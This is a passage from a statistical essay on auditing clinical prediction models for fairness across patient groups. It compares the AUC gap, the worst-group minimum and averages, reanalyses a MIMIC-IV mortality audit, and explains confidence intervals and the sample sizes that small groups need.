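Zong and colleagues make an exception for scarce resources, such as intensive care beds, where one patient's gain is another's loss. They suggest giving priority to parity there and to max-min in diagnosis. The distinction is sensible, but the AUC gap is a poor measure of parity in allocating scarce resources, because patients from different groups compete for the same beds and each group's AUC compares only patients within that group.

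### Why the gap still matters

The minimum AUC can rise even when the worst-served group is being neglected. Suppose a vendor updates a model, and the AUC rises from 0.70 to 0.72 in the worst-served group and from 0.80 to 0.90 in all the others. The gap has grown from 0.10 to 0.18, and the hospital should ask why the update helped the other groups five times as much. Prediction may be harder in the worst-served group, or the vendor may not have collected enough data on it. Zong and colleagues found that some training methods improved results for every group but sometimes widened the gap, and they concluded that whether this is fairer depends on the application.

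Mittelstadt and colleagues, who are among the sharpest critics of parity, object to using gaps to choose which model to deploy, but even they call gaps "a helpful warning" that a system may be harming groups in different ways. An auditor can therefore investigate a gap without committing anyone to closing it.

The law gives hospitals another reason to measure gaps. To show discrimination, a person has to show that they were treated worse than someone else, and a hospital could hardly answer that complaint by pointing out that its lowest AUC was respectable. Measuring gaps also matters for trust, because patients who learn that a model is less reliable for people like them will want to know why, and a hospital that has never compared its groups cannot tell them.

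However, courts have sometimes accepted levelling down, which is equality that helps nobody. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court allowed the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them. In another American case, a school had kept a student out of the National Honor Society partly because she was pregnant. She won her case, and the school district then left the programme. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that such remedies can add to the original insult, because they suggest that the better-off would rather lose a benefit than share it. They also say that levelling down is harder to justify under European Union law, which puts more weight on real opportunities than on identical treatment. These cases support measuring the gap between groups, but they are a poor guide to how to close it.

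Levelling down can be defensible as a temporary way to apply pressure. During a dispute over same-sex marriage, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to any couple until the courts resolved the matter, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. A hospital could similarly refuse to use model A for anyone until the vendor improved it for group 5. The other 9,800 patients would go without a good model in the meantime, so this makes sense only if the vendor can realistically fix the problem and the refusal gives it a reason to.

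### Pareto dominance

Some models can be compared without judging whose results matter more. One model dominates another if its AUC is at least as high in every group and higher in at least one. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) defines dominance using each group's average prediction error, but the same idea applies to AUC. The models that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front. If a hospital uses a model that is not on the front, another candidate would raise the AUC for at least one group without lowering it for any other.

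Model C dominates D because its AUC is 0.02 to 0.05 higher in every group. A, B and C do not dominate one another, because A is best in groups 1 to 4 and C is best in group 5, with B in between. The hospital can therefore discard D, even though D has the smallest gap, but it still has to choose among the other three.

Martinez and colleagues propose choosing the model on the Pareto front that performs best on its worst group. They call this minimax Pareto fairness because it minimizes the largest group error. For AUC, this means choosing the undominated model with the highest minimum, which here is C, with 0.77.

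When a hospital chooses by the highest minimum, the Pareto condition matters only if models tie. Suppose model E had AUCs of 0.78 in groups 1 to 4 and 0.77 in group 5. Its minimum would equal C's, but C would be better for 9,800 patients, so the condition rules E out. If one model alone has the highest minimum, it is on the Pareto front, because any model that dominated it would have a minimum at least as high. The model with the best size-weighted average or macro-average is also on the front. Without ties, the gap is the only one of these summaries that can lead a hospital to choose a dominated model.

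The model with the highest minimum AUC does at least as well in every group as any model with a gap of zero, because a zero-gap model's minimum is its AUC in every group. Martinez and colleagues prove the equivalent result for prediction error. They conclude that policymakers who want exact equality should start from the minimax model and then worsen the results of the better-served groups. This shows how much performance those groups lose for the sake of equality.

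With three or more groups, the model with the smallest gap can differ from the model with the highest minimum, even on the Pareto front. Suppose one model has AUCs of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.78 in three groups, and another has 0.84, 0.85 and 0.76 in the same three groups. Neither dominates the other. The second has a smaller gap (0.09 against 0.12) but a lower minimum (0.76 against 0.78).

Martinez and colleagues tested their method by predicting deaths in intensive care from clinical notes in MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database. They formed eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. Each group therefore contained only patients who died or only patients who survived, so its accuracy could be calculated but its AUC could not.

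| Model | Accuracy, all patients | Average of groups | Worst group | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 61.9% | 19.0% | 80.5 |
| Training with groups of equal size | 79.4% | 77.5% | 66.8% | 22.6 |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2% | 78.3% | 72.6% | 17.1 |
| Minimax Pareto, adjusted for equal accuracy | 72.4% | 72.3% | 72.0% | 11.4 |

The ordinary model has the highest accuracy over all patients because most patients survive and it is good at recognizing survivors. It was wrong about four in five patients in its worst group, presumably one made up of patients who died. The minimax Pareto method raised the worst group's accuracy by 54 points and lowered accuracy over all patients by 13. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a death than to raise a false alarm. The final adjustment is much harder to defend, because it narrowed the gap by about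 6 points but lowered the average of the groups by 6 points and did not improve the worst group.

### Parity and max-min on chest X-rays

In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) asked whether parity or the best worst-group result is the more sensible goal in medicine. They used 376,206 chest X-rays from Boston (MIMIC-CXR) and 222,792 from Stanford (CheXpert). Their models predicted whether an image showed a collapsed lung, a fracture or no abnormality. They grouped patients by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by four age bands.

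They compared ordinary training with nine alternatives. Four aimed at equalized odds, which requires the same sensitivity and false positive rate in every group. Three, including the method of Lahoti and colleagues, aimed to help the worst-served patients. The two simple methods were training a separate model for each group and "balancing", which repeats images from smaller groups until all groups are the same size in training. For each method, they chose the settings that gave the highest worst-group AUC on data held back from training.

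None of the methods did significantly better than balancing in the worst group on any measure, and those that aimed at equalized odds did worse. Zhang and colleagues gradually increased the penalty for unequal results in three of these methods. With a large enough penalty, the differences in sensitivity and false positive rate between ethnic groups disappeared. But AUC fell substantially, calibration worsened, and no group's overall performance improved. Any gain in sensitivity came with more false positives.

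This is good evidence that developers can easily end up levelling down when they pursue parity. It is weaker evidence about the AUC gap, because none of these methods was designed to close it. Equalized odds concerns error rates at a threshold, which can differ between groups even when their AUCs are similar. For example, with ordinary training, the AUC did not differ significantly between Black and White patients in Boston, but at a fixed threshold the model missed disease more often in Black patients who had it than in White patients who had it.

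Zhang and colleagues favour maximising the worst group's performance, partly because a developer can then equalise performance across groups by making the other groups' results worse. Starting with an equal model and raising the worst group's performance to the best achievable level is much harder. They also recommend choosing a model on the Pareto front and warn that not every gap needs correcting.

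The study's own data gave a good reason for this caution. The AUC for recognizing a normal X-ray was much lower in older patients. A program had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, so a radiologist on the team checked 1,200 reports that the program had labeled as normal and found that only 64.1% were. The labels were least reliable for patients over 80 and most reliable for those under 40, so some of the apparent gap between age groups may reflect labeling errors. Forcing the model to perform equally across groups on such labels could make it worse for real patients.

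In a later and broader comparison, Zong and colleagues also found no method significantly better than ordinary training. However, when they used minimax Pareto selection to choose among the models they had already trained, the worst-group AUC was significantly higher than when they picked the model with the best overall performance. The overall AUC was not significantly lower.

### When a smaller gap counts as progress

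*Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Franco, Mahlow and colleagues, 2026) guarded against levelling down by counting a smaller AUC gap as progress only if the overall AUC fell by no more than 0.02. The study tested two conventional classifiers and two simulated quantum ones on photographs of skin lesions, grouped by skin type, and on chest X-rays, grouped by age. It tried three fairness methods with each classifier on each set of images, which gave 24 combinations.

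Of the 24 combinations, 17 narrowed the gap, and 14 of those also met the condition on overall AUC. One of the three that did not meet it had the smallest gap on the skin images, 0.011. This combination reduced the gap by 0.148 but lowered the overall AUC from 0.737 to 0.695. Another combination reduced the gap by almost as much, to 0.083, and raised the overall AUC from 0.793 to 0.808. Choosing between the two by the gap alone would favor the model with an AUC of 0.695.

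The rule improves on the gap alone, but it has a loophole. Suppose three groups have AUCs of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and the middle group has 90% of the patients. If a fairness method changes these AUCs to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.69, the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.13 and the overall AUC will probably barely change. The method passes even though it lowers the AUC for two groups and raises it for none. Franco and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest applying the limit to each group in future. They had calculated group AUCs only for the original models, so they could not tell whether the worst group had improved.

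The limit of 0.02 is also small compared with the variation in AUC between repeated runs, which was typically about 0.03 on the X-rays and 0.05 on the skin images, so some combinations may have passed or failed by luck. Passing also does not make a model acceptable. On the X-rays, the original models had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.65 for patients aged 40 or under, and gaps of at least 0.18 remained whichever method Franco and colleagues used.

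A stricter rule would count a smaller gap as progress only if the minimum AUC also rises and no group's AUC falls by more than a small amount agreed in advance. An auditor can apply this rule using only the group AUCs from before and after the change.

### Which summary to use

| Practical question | What to report |
|---|---|
| Which model ranks patients best within their groups, for this hospital's mix of patients? | Size-weighted average |
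| How well does a method work across kinds of patients, whatever the local mix? | Macro-average, for one attribute at a time |
| Which model is best for the group it serves worst? | Minimum, with the name of the group |
| Is the model good enough for every group? | Minimum, compared with a floor set in advance |
| Is there a difference between groups that someone should investigate? | Gap, with the names of the highest and lowest groups |
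| Did a change make the model fairer? | Minimum and gap before and after, with the change in each group |

The minimum and the size-weighted average are usually the most useful pair for choosing a model, because together they show how much performance the other groups lose when the worst group improves. Going from A to B raises the minimum by 0.14 and lowers the average by 0.023. Going from B to C lowers the average by slightly more, 0.028, but raises the minimum by only another 0.03. Many hospitals would accept the first change but not the second, and so choose B, even though it has neither the best minimum nor the best size-weighted average.

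## When a small group decides the minimum

The four models in the earlier comparison had exact AUCs, but a real audit can only estimate each group's AUC from the patients who happen to be in the test set. Different patients would give a different estimate. The difference is usually slight for a large group, but for a small group it can be large enough to determine which group scores lowest and therefore what the minimum AUC is. This probably happened in the MIMIC-IV audit.

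### The MIMIC-IV audit

Meng and colleagues released their audit as a preprint, then published the same AUC results in a journal as *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2022). They included each patient's first intensive care stay at the Boston hospital if the patient was at least 15 years old and the stay lasted between 12 hours and 10 days. Of these 45,768 stays, 43,005 had at least 24 hours of records. They trained the networks on a random 60% of the stays, tuned them on 20% and tested them on the remaining 20%.

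The networks used 164 variables for each patient: 122 measurements and treatments, 33 other illnesses, five demographic variables and four about the admission. One network, AutoInt, uses summary values from the first day, such as the lowest, highest and mean of each measurement. The other four (LSTM, TCN, Transformer and IMV-LSTM) process the measurements hour by hour.

For each network, Meng and colleagues calculated the AUC in each of the 16 groups. They then repeated the audit on patients who had a blood cancer (lymphoma, leukaemia or multiple myeloma) or a cancer that had spread. The table below shows in bold the networks whose minimum is the AUC of the smallest group.

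| Network | Patients | Overall AUC | Macro-average | Minimum | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInt | All | 0.900 | 0.897 | 0.832 | 0.882 |
| LSTM | All | 0.941 | 0.939 | 0.896 | 0.932 |
| TCN | All | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.883 | 0.948 |
| Transformer | All | 0.941 | 0.939 | 0.898 | 0.953 |
| IMV-LSTM | All | 0.955 | 0.954 | 0.918 | 0.968 |
| AutoInt | Cancer | 0.795 | 0.783 | **0.546** | **0.546** |
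| LSTM | Cancer | 0.842 | 0.830 | 0.726 | 0.777 |
| TCN | Cancer | 0.832 | 0.822 | **0.696** | **0.696** |
| Transformer | Cancer | 0.839 | 0.830 | 0.778 | 0.823 |
| IMV-LSTM | Cancer | 0.884 | 0.879 | 0.845 | 0.862 |

IMV-LSTM has the highest figure in every column and AutoInt the lowest, for all patients and for cancer patients. A hospital choosing among these five networks would therefore pick IMV-LSTM whichever summary it used.

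The summaries matter more for the conclusion about fairness. Meng and colleagues concluded that the networks were "in general fair", but less so for cancer patients, because the largest AUC gap was 0.08 among all patients and 0.11 among those with cancer. These gaps come from a chart that combines the five networks. AutoInt's gap among cancer patients must be at least 0.237, since its highest group AUC cannot be below its macro-average of 0.783. The preprint's abstract describes all five networks as generally fair. The journal's abstract omits that description and reports unfairness, based on differences in who received mechanical ventilation and on the networks' unequal reliance on race rather than on AUC gaps.

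Taken at face value, AutoInt's minimum AUC of 0.546 would mean that the model ranks the cancer patients in one group little better than chance.

### How many deaths are behind the figure

The study does not report how many patients were in that group or how uncertain its AUC is, but the totals in the preprint's appendix allow an estimate.

Meng and colleagues list 1,094 patients with blood cancer, of whom 167 died, and 2,486 with cancer that had spread, of whom 418 died. If no patient had both, there were 3,580 cancer patients and 585 deaths. The test set probably included about a fifth of them, or 716 patients and 117 deaths. Asian patients are the smallest of the 16 groups in the full data, with 2.9% of the patients and 3.3% of the deaths. If those percentages also hold among cancer patients, the test set had about 21 Asian patients with cancer, and about 4 of them died.

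This is only an estimate. Some patients probably had both kinds of cancer, which would make the numbers smaller, and cancer may be more common in some ethnic groups than in others. The random split could easily have put two deaths or six in the test set instead of four. The smallest group might have been Hispanic patients, with an estimated 25 patients and 3 deaths.

The AUCs allow a rough check on the number of deaths, because an AUC is the share of pairs of one death and one survivor that the model ranks in the right order, with ties counted as half. Four deaths and 17 survivors make 68 pairs, which can't produce AutoInt's AUC of 0.546 (37 pairs give 0.544, and 37 and a half give 0.551). Five deaths and 26 survivors make 130 pairs, which would fit the smallest-group AUC of all five networks, with 71 pairs in the right order for AutoInt and 112 for IMV-LSTM. Other combinations would fit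 too, but the group very likely had only a handful of deaths.

With so few deaths, one unusual patient in the test set can determine whether the network looks useless or fairly good. Suppose the network ranked the four patients who died above 15, 13, 8 and 1 of the 17 survivors. Then 37 of the 68 pairs are in the right order, and the AUC is 0.54. If the network had ranked the last patient above 15 survivors too, the AUC would be 51/68, or 0.75.

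### The standard error of a group's AUC

A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate from a sample and the true value. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the standard error of an AUC that needs only the AUC and the numbers of cases and non-cases:

SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀) )

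Here A is the true AUC, n₁ is the number of cases and n₀ is the number of non-cases. Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen cases both outrank a randomly chosen non-case. Q₂ is the probability that a randomly chosen case outranks two randomly chosen non-cases. If every pair consisted of two new patients, the first term, A(1 − A), would be enough. The other terms are needed because each patient appears in many pairs, so one patient with a misleading score can put many pairs in the wrong order.

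The exact values of Q₁ and Q₂ depend on how the scores are distributed. Hanley and McNeil found that this makes little difference to the standard error, and they suggest two simple approximations:

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Suppose AutoInt's true AUC for Asian patients with cancer is 0.80, close to its overall AUC of 0.795 for cancer patients. Then A² is 0.64, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. With 4 deaths and 17 survivors, the numerator is 0.16 + 3 × 0.0267 + 16 × 0.0711 = 1.378. Dividing by 4 × 17 = 68 gives 0.0203, and the square root of that, the standard error, is 0.14.

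The observed AUC of 0.546 is therefore about 1.8 standard errors below 0.80. Statisticians usually treat a difference within about two standard errors as compatible with chance, so AutoInt could rank this group as well as it ranks other cancer patients and still produce an AUC this low. With 5 deaths and 26 survivors, the standard error would be 0.125 and the result would be 2.0 standard errors below 0.80, which is borderline.

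The rule of two standard errors assumes that estimates are spread symmetrically around the true AUC. In simulations, Hanley and McNeil found that estimates are skewed towards 0.5, especially when the data are equivalent to fewer than about five misranked independent pairs. The 21 patients are equivalent to about eight independent pairs, of which a model with an AUC of 0.80 would misrank 1.6 on average. Such a model would rank four or fewer of the eight correctly only about 6% of the time, but an audit of 16 groups and five networks has many chances to produce such a result.

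When an outcome is rare, the number of cases largely determines the standard error. Adding survivors to the Asian group would barely help, because with 4 deaths the standard error would still be 0.13 even if the number of survivors were unlimited. Lowering it to 0.04 would require at least 45 deaths. The table below uses the same estimation method for all five ethnicity groups, assuming a true AUC of 0.80 in each.

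| Cancer patients in the test set (estimates) | Patients | Deaths | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 488 | 71 | 0.03 |
| Black | 66 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Other | 34 | 5 | 0.12 |
| Hispanic | 25 | 3 | 0.16 |
| Asian | 21 | 4 | 0.14 |

Only the AUC for White patients is reasonably precise.

All five networks had a lower AUC in the smallest group than among cancer patients overall, but this is weaker evidence than five independent tests would be, because the networks were tested on the same patients. If one patient died unexpectedly after a day of normal readings, every network would probably give that patient a low score, which would lower all five AUCs. Averaging the five results would not remove this error.

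Comparisons between networks can also depend on very few pairs. Among cancer patients, LSTM and Transformer have the same macro-average, and LSTM has a slightly higher overall AUC. Transformer looks clearly better in the smallest group, at 0.823 against 0.777. If that group had 130 pairs, the difference would be six pairs. It could arise because Transformer ranked one patient who died above six more survivors than LSTM did.

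The overall AUCs in the study do give good evidence of a problem. AutoInt's overall AUC falls from 0.900 among all patients to 0.795 among those with cancer. The second figure depends on about 117 deaths and has a standard error of about 0.026, so the fall is about four standard errors. The other networks' AUCs fall by 0.07 to 0.11. All five networks evidently rank cancer patients less accurately than patients overall, in line with the lower AUCs that Meng and colleagues found in groups with higher mortality.

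### How much one group moves each summary

Dropping AutoInt's lowest group, which has an AUC of 0.546, would raise the macro-average of the 16 groups by only 0.016, from 0.783 to 0.799. For TCN, dropping the group with an AUC of 0.696 would raise it by 0.008, from 0.822 to 0.830.

The minimum could move much further. Without the smallest group, AutoInt's minimum would be its second-lowest group AUC. Meng and colleagues do not report that value, but it could be as high as 0.799. When the lowest group's AUC changes, the minimum changes by the same amount as long as that group stays lowest, while the macro-average of 16 groups changes by a sixteenth as much.

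The macro-average is this stable partly because it covers many groups. Calculating it for ethnicity alone makes it easier to interpret but leaves only five groups, four of them small. Given the standard errors in the table above, the macro-average over ethnicity would have a standard error of about 0.05, because it gives the least precise AUCs as much weight as the most precise one. The size-weighted average would have a standard error of about 0.03, because three-quarters of its weight would fall on White patients.

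Still, errors in the macro-average tend to cancel out, because the chance selection of test patients raises the measured AUC for some groups and lowers it for others. Over many audits, the macro-average would be right on average, unlike the minimum.

### Why the minimum is too low on average

Suppose a model has a true AUC of 0.80 in each of five groups, and an auditor measures each with a standard error of 0.04. The true minimum is 0.80, but the measured AUCs will scatter around it, and the auditor reports the lowest. That figure will be above 0.80 only if all five measurements are too high, which has a probability of 1 in 32. Otherwise, the reported minimum makes the model look worse than it is.

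The expected size of this error is a standard problem in statistics. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected minimum is the true AUC minus c standard errors, where c depends only on the number of groups, K. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an integral from which c can be calculated:

c = K ∫ x Φ(x)ᴷ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

The integral runs over all values of x, φ is the normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal value is below x. For five groups, c is 1.163, according to a table from the University of Washington, so the expected minimum is 0.80 − 1.163 × 0.04, which is about 0.753. For 16 groups, c is 1.766 and the expected minimum is 0.729. Increasing the number of groups from five to 16 therefore lowers the expected minimum by more than 0.02, even though the model is the same and performs equally well for every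 group.

The 16 groups in the MIMIC-IV audit overlap, so their errors are not independent and the expected drop would be somewhat smaller than this formula gives. The formula does suit groups defined by a single attribute, because they share no patients.

A single imprecise group can produce a similar error. Suppose every group's true AUC is 0.80, and the auditor measures all of them almost exactly except one, whose estimate has a standard error of 0.14. Half the time, that estimate is above 0.80 and the minimum is about 0.80. The other half of the time, that estimate is the minimum and falls 0.11 below the other groups on average. The expected minimum is therefore about 0.744, which is lower than with five groups that each have a standard error of 0.04.

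Both problems can occur together in a real audit. If AutoInt had a true AUC of exactly 0.80 among cancer patients of every ethnicity, the standard errors in the table above imply an expected minimum of about 0.66. The minimum would be 0.546 or lower about one time in nine. TCN's minimum of 0.696 would be ordinary for a network that ranked all five groups equally well.

Dividing patients more finely lowers the minimum because there are more groups and each has fewer patients. Hanley and McNeil note that halving a standard error takes four times as many patients, so halving a group multiplies its standard error by about 1.4. The table below starts from the five groups with a standard error of 0.04 and splits each first into two and then into four. The true AUC is 0.80 throughout.

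| Number of groups | Standard error of each | Expected macro-average | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.80 | 0.753 |
| 10 | 0.057 | 0.80 | 0.713 |
| 20 | 0.080 | 0.80 | 0.651 |

An auditor who split the groups into smaller ones to check more carefully for unfairness would report a minimum AUC 0.10 lower, even though the model was not unfair.

*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) describes a collection of pictures redrawn in different artistic styles, in which each combination of subject and style is a group. K subjects and K styles therefore make K² groups. On some of the smaller sets of pictures, accuracy in the worst group fell to nearly zero as K increased, while accuracy over all groups remained relatively high. A larger K also gives the model more subjects to tell apart, so noise does not explain the whole drop, but *Stylized Meta-Album* attributes part of it to taking the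 minimum over many small groups.

*Stylized Meta-Album* also approximates the expected drop as the standard error multiplied by √(2 ln K²), where K² is again the number of groups. This works for very large numbers of groups. For 16 groups it gives 2.35 standard errors instead of the correct 1.77, so the exact values are better for audits with an ordinary number of groups.

Adding groups can also lower the minimum because it makes an audit more likely to include a group that the model really does serve badly, and finding such groups is the purpose of an audit. But the minimum falls in much the same way when a group's AUC is low only by chance.

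The AUC gap has the same weakness to a greater degree, because the highest group AUC tends to be too high and the lowest too low. If the true gap is zero and each group's AUC has a standard error of 0.04, the expected gap is 0.093 with five groups and 0.141 with 16. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) points out that common measures of disparity between groups ignore sampling error, and that the bias this causes is largest when some groups are small. Statisticians can correct for much of this bias, but the correction does not show how well a model ranks patients within any particular small group.

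### When the bad result is real

The data are too limited to show that AutoInt works well for Asian patients with cancer. Its AUC of 0.546 comes from 4 deaths and 17 survivors, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.87. The true AUC could be 0.80, but it could also be 0.50, which would mean that AutoInt ranks these patients' risk no better than chance.

A significance test would help little. If the auditor flagged the group only when its AUC was significantly below 0.80 in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the measured AUC would have to be below about 0.57, given the standard error of 0.14. If the true AUC were 0.65, the test would flag the group only about 30% of the time. Even if AutoInt ranked these patients at random, the test would miss the problem about one time in three.

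Hanley and McNeil warned in 1982 that when a small study finds no significant difference, there is a real possibility that it has missed one. They calculated that to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an AUC of 0.70 from one of 0.80, a study needs 158 cases and 158 non-cases for each AUC. The MIMIC-IV test set had only about 117 deaths among cancer patients of all ethnicities combined. An audit of this size could not have reliably detected an AUC difference of 0.10 between any two ethnicity groups with cancer.

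The low AUC is still weak evidence of a problem. Suppose an auditor initially thought there was a 10% chance that AutoInt ranked this group at random and a 90% chance that its true AUC was 0.80. An observed AUC of 0.546 is roughly four times as likely if the ranking is random as it is if the true AUC is 0.80. The auditor should now put the chance of random ranking at about 30%, and few hospitals would ignore a 30% chance that a risk score is worthless for some of their patients.

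TCN's results give some reason to suspect noise. Among all patients, its AUC in the smallest group was 0.948, above its overall AUC of 0.937. If the smallest group was Asian patients in both analyses, TCN's AUC for Asian patients was slightly above its overall AUC among all patients but the lowest of any group among patients with cancer. Chance variation in a few cancer patients is a simpler explanation than a failure specific to Asian patients with cancer. This argument is weaker for AutoInt, because its AUC in the smallest group was below its overall AUC in both analyses.

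Excluding small groups prevents them from deciding the minimum, but the metric then can't show whether the model fails them. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* objects that this risks "further marginalizing already marginalized groups".

Performance can sometimes be measured usefully even in a small group. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) tested ways of estimating error rates in small groups, using a model of COVID-19 risk. The estimates were useful for Black patients, even though the data contained only 11 Black patients whom the model had wrongly classed as low-risk, but the intervals for American Indian and Alaska Native patients were still too wide to be useful. The study measured error rates at a threshold, so its numbers do not transfer directly to AUC, but its results are a good reason to calculate the interval for each small group before concluding that the group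 cannot be measured.

The rule for passing an audit also affects whether anyone collects better data. If a model passes unless the auditor can prove a disparity, a vendor benefits from testing it on as few minority patients as possible, because a disparity is hard to prove with a small sample. If the vendor instead has to show that the model reaches an acceptable AUC in every group, a small sample makes passing harder, so the vendor has a reason to find more patients. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes fairness metrics based on hypothesis tests and reports experiments in which these metrics encouraged developers to gather more data. If the vendor had to show an acceptable AUC, AutoInt would not pass for Asian patients with cancer. A network that scored 0.80 on the same 21 patients would not pass either, because its 95% interval would still extend down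 to about 0.52.

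## Estimating performance in small groups

An auditor with only a few cases in a group can report how uncertain the group's AUC is, look for more patients, or use statistical methods that borrow information from other groups. Every audit should start by reporting the uncertainty, because doing so takes almost no extra work.

### An interval for every group

For each group, the results table should give the numbers of cases and non-cases, the AUC and a 95% confidence interval. In theory, such intervals contain the true AUC in 95% of samples, but when a group has only a handful of cases, the percentage is often lower.

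Much statistical software uses the DeLong method to calculate a confidence interval for the AUC. For each case, the method calculates the share of non-cases that the case outranks, and for each non-case, the share of cases that outrank it. The squared standard error is the variance of the first set of shares divided by the number of cases, plus the variance of the second set divided by the number of non-cases. The interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the AUC.

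Four cases provide only four shares from which to estimate a variance. In the earlier example, a network ranked the four patients who died above 15, 13, 8 and 1 of the 17 survivors, respectively, giving an AUC of 0.54 with a DeLong standard error of 0.20. If the last patient had ranked above 15 survivors, the AUC would be 0.75 and the standard error 0.13. A change in one patient's rank can therefore alter both the estimate and its apparent precision.

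The main alternative is the bootstrap, which draws patients from the group at random with replacement, recalculates the AUC, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of these AUCs form the interval. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* used 1,000 resamples per group and skipped any that contained only cases or only non-cases. But if a group has only four cases, drawing four of them with replacement can produce only 35 different combinations.

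*Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (Tasche, 2009) tested bootstrap and normal-approximation confidence intervals for AUC on simulated credit scores, where the cases are borrowers who default. The mathematics is the same for patients. With 250 non-cases and 15 or fewer cases, 95% intervals missed the true AUC too often. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow up to about 20 cases. Normal-approximation intervals did better and worked reasonably well with ten cases, but not necessarily with five.

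A high AUC can also push the usual 95% interval above 1, the maximum possible value. For example, an AUC of 0.95 with a standard error of 0.04 gives an interval of 0.87 to 1.03. The standard solution is to calculate the interval for log(AUC / (1 − AUC)) and convert the ends back, which gives 0.78 to 0.99. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, simulated studies of 40 patients with a true AUC of 0.90. Three common intervals contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time, while the converted interval did so slightly more than 95% of the time. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) found the converted DeLong interval accurate with as few as 63 patients in total.

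In the main simulations by Kottas and colleagues, half the patients were cases, a balance that is rare in hospital data. When only one patient in ten was a case, the converted interval still had nearly the right coverage. Their own simpler interval, which uses only the AUC and the total number of patients, contained the true AUC only 76% to 78% of the time.

If every case in a small group outranks every non-case, the AUC is 1 and these methods fail. Every bootstrap resample also has an AUC of 1, the DeLong standard error is zero, and the converted interval cannot be calculated. For a group with 4 deaths and 17 survivors, one version of the simple interval runs from 0.976 to 1, which is far too narrow. A more realistic approach treats these patients as about eight independent pairs, all ranked correctly. Wilson's interval for a proportion is then 0.68 to 1.

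An auditor can also use data from several groups to estimate the uncertainty in one group's AUC. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) found that intervals based on each group's own bootstrap were too narrow. Averaging the variance estimates over all groups and adjusting for group size produced intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should. The auditor can do something similar by entering the model's overall AUC and the group's numbers of cases and non-cases into the Hanley–McNeil formula. For groups with fewer than about 20 cases, that seems safer than relying on a variance estimated from the group alone.

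### Testing many groups

The more groups an auditor tests, the more likely it is that one will look bad by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 16 groups the auditor flags a group only if its p-value is below about 0.003, instead of 0.05. If the standard error of a group's AUC is 0.04, the AUC must then be 0.12 below the comparison value to be flagged, instead of 0.08.

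A less strict approach, used in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), is to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) does this too, but flags a group only if the disparity exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance. The tolerance is useful because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a very large group. Neither method makes it easier to detect a problem in a group with four cases.

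Corrections of this kind also require each test to be valid. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Bonsu, 2026) simulated comparisons of two models within one group. In groups of 25 patients, the procedure reported a difference 61% of the time when the models did not differ. Its results matched the theory more closely in groups of about 200 or more.

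### Planning for enough cases

A common rule of thumb is to test a model on at least 100 cases and 100 non-cases. Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025), in *powerROC*, argue for calculating the required sample size instead. Their free online tool does this from the expected AUC, the share of patients who are cases and the desired width of the confidence interval. They recommend a width of at most 0.10, or 0.05 on each side.

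For an AUC of 0.80 and an outcome that affects 10% of patients, their formula gives 84 cases among 836 patients, while the Hanley–McNeil formula gives 114 among 1,140. The results differ because Hanley and McNeil assume that cases vary more in how many non-cases they outrank, and this variation produces most of the error when cases are rare. About 120 cases among 1,200 patients is enough by either formula. The table below uses the more conservative Hanley–McNeil formula.

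| True AUC | Cases needed for ±0.10 | Cases needed for ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 36 among 360 patients | 142 among 1,420 patients |
| 0.80 | 29 among 290 patients | 114 among 1,140 patients |
| 0.90 | 17 among 170 patients | 67 among 670 patients |

These numbers apply to each group separately. The MIMIC-IV data contain 104 deaths among Asian patients, so even an auditor who tested on every record could not quite estimate the AUC for this group to within ±0.05. For Asian patients with cancer, the auditor would need about 30 test sets like the one Meng and colleagues used.

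A hospital that wants to show that a model's AUC exceeds a floor should choose a sample large enough that the lower end of the confidence interval is likely to exceed it too. In an example from *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, the true AUC is 0.90, and a study of 412 patients, half of them cases, has an 80% chance of producing an interval entirely above 0.85. A 2025 series by Riley and colleagues, cited in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026), gives guidance on how many patients researchers need to develop fair and precise models, rather than to test them.

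The easiest place to find extra cases is often the hospital's own archive. A hospital that buys a model can test it on all its records, provided that the vendor did not train on them, whereas researchers who train a model must hold back some patients for testing. The hospital can also combine several years of records, or join other hospitals that use the same model. The result is then an average over those years and hospitals, so a recent decline in the model's performance for a group may be hard to see.

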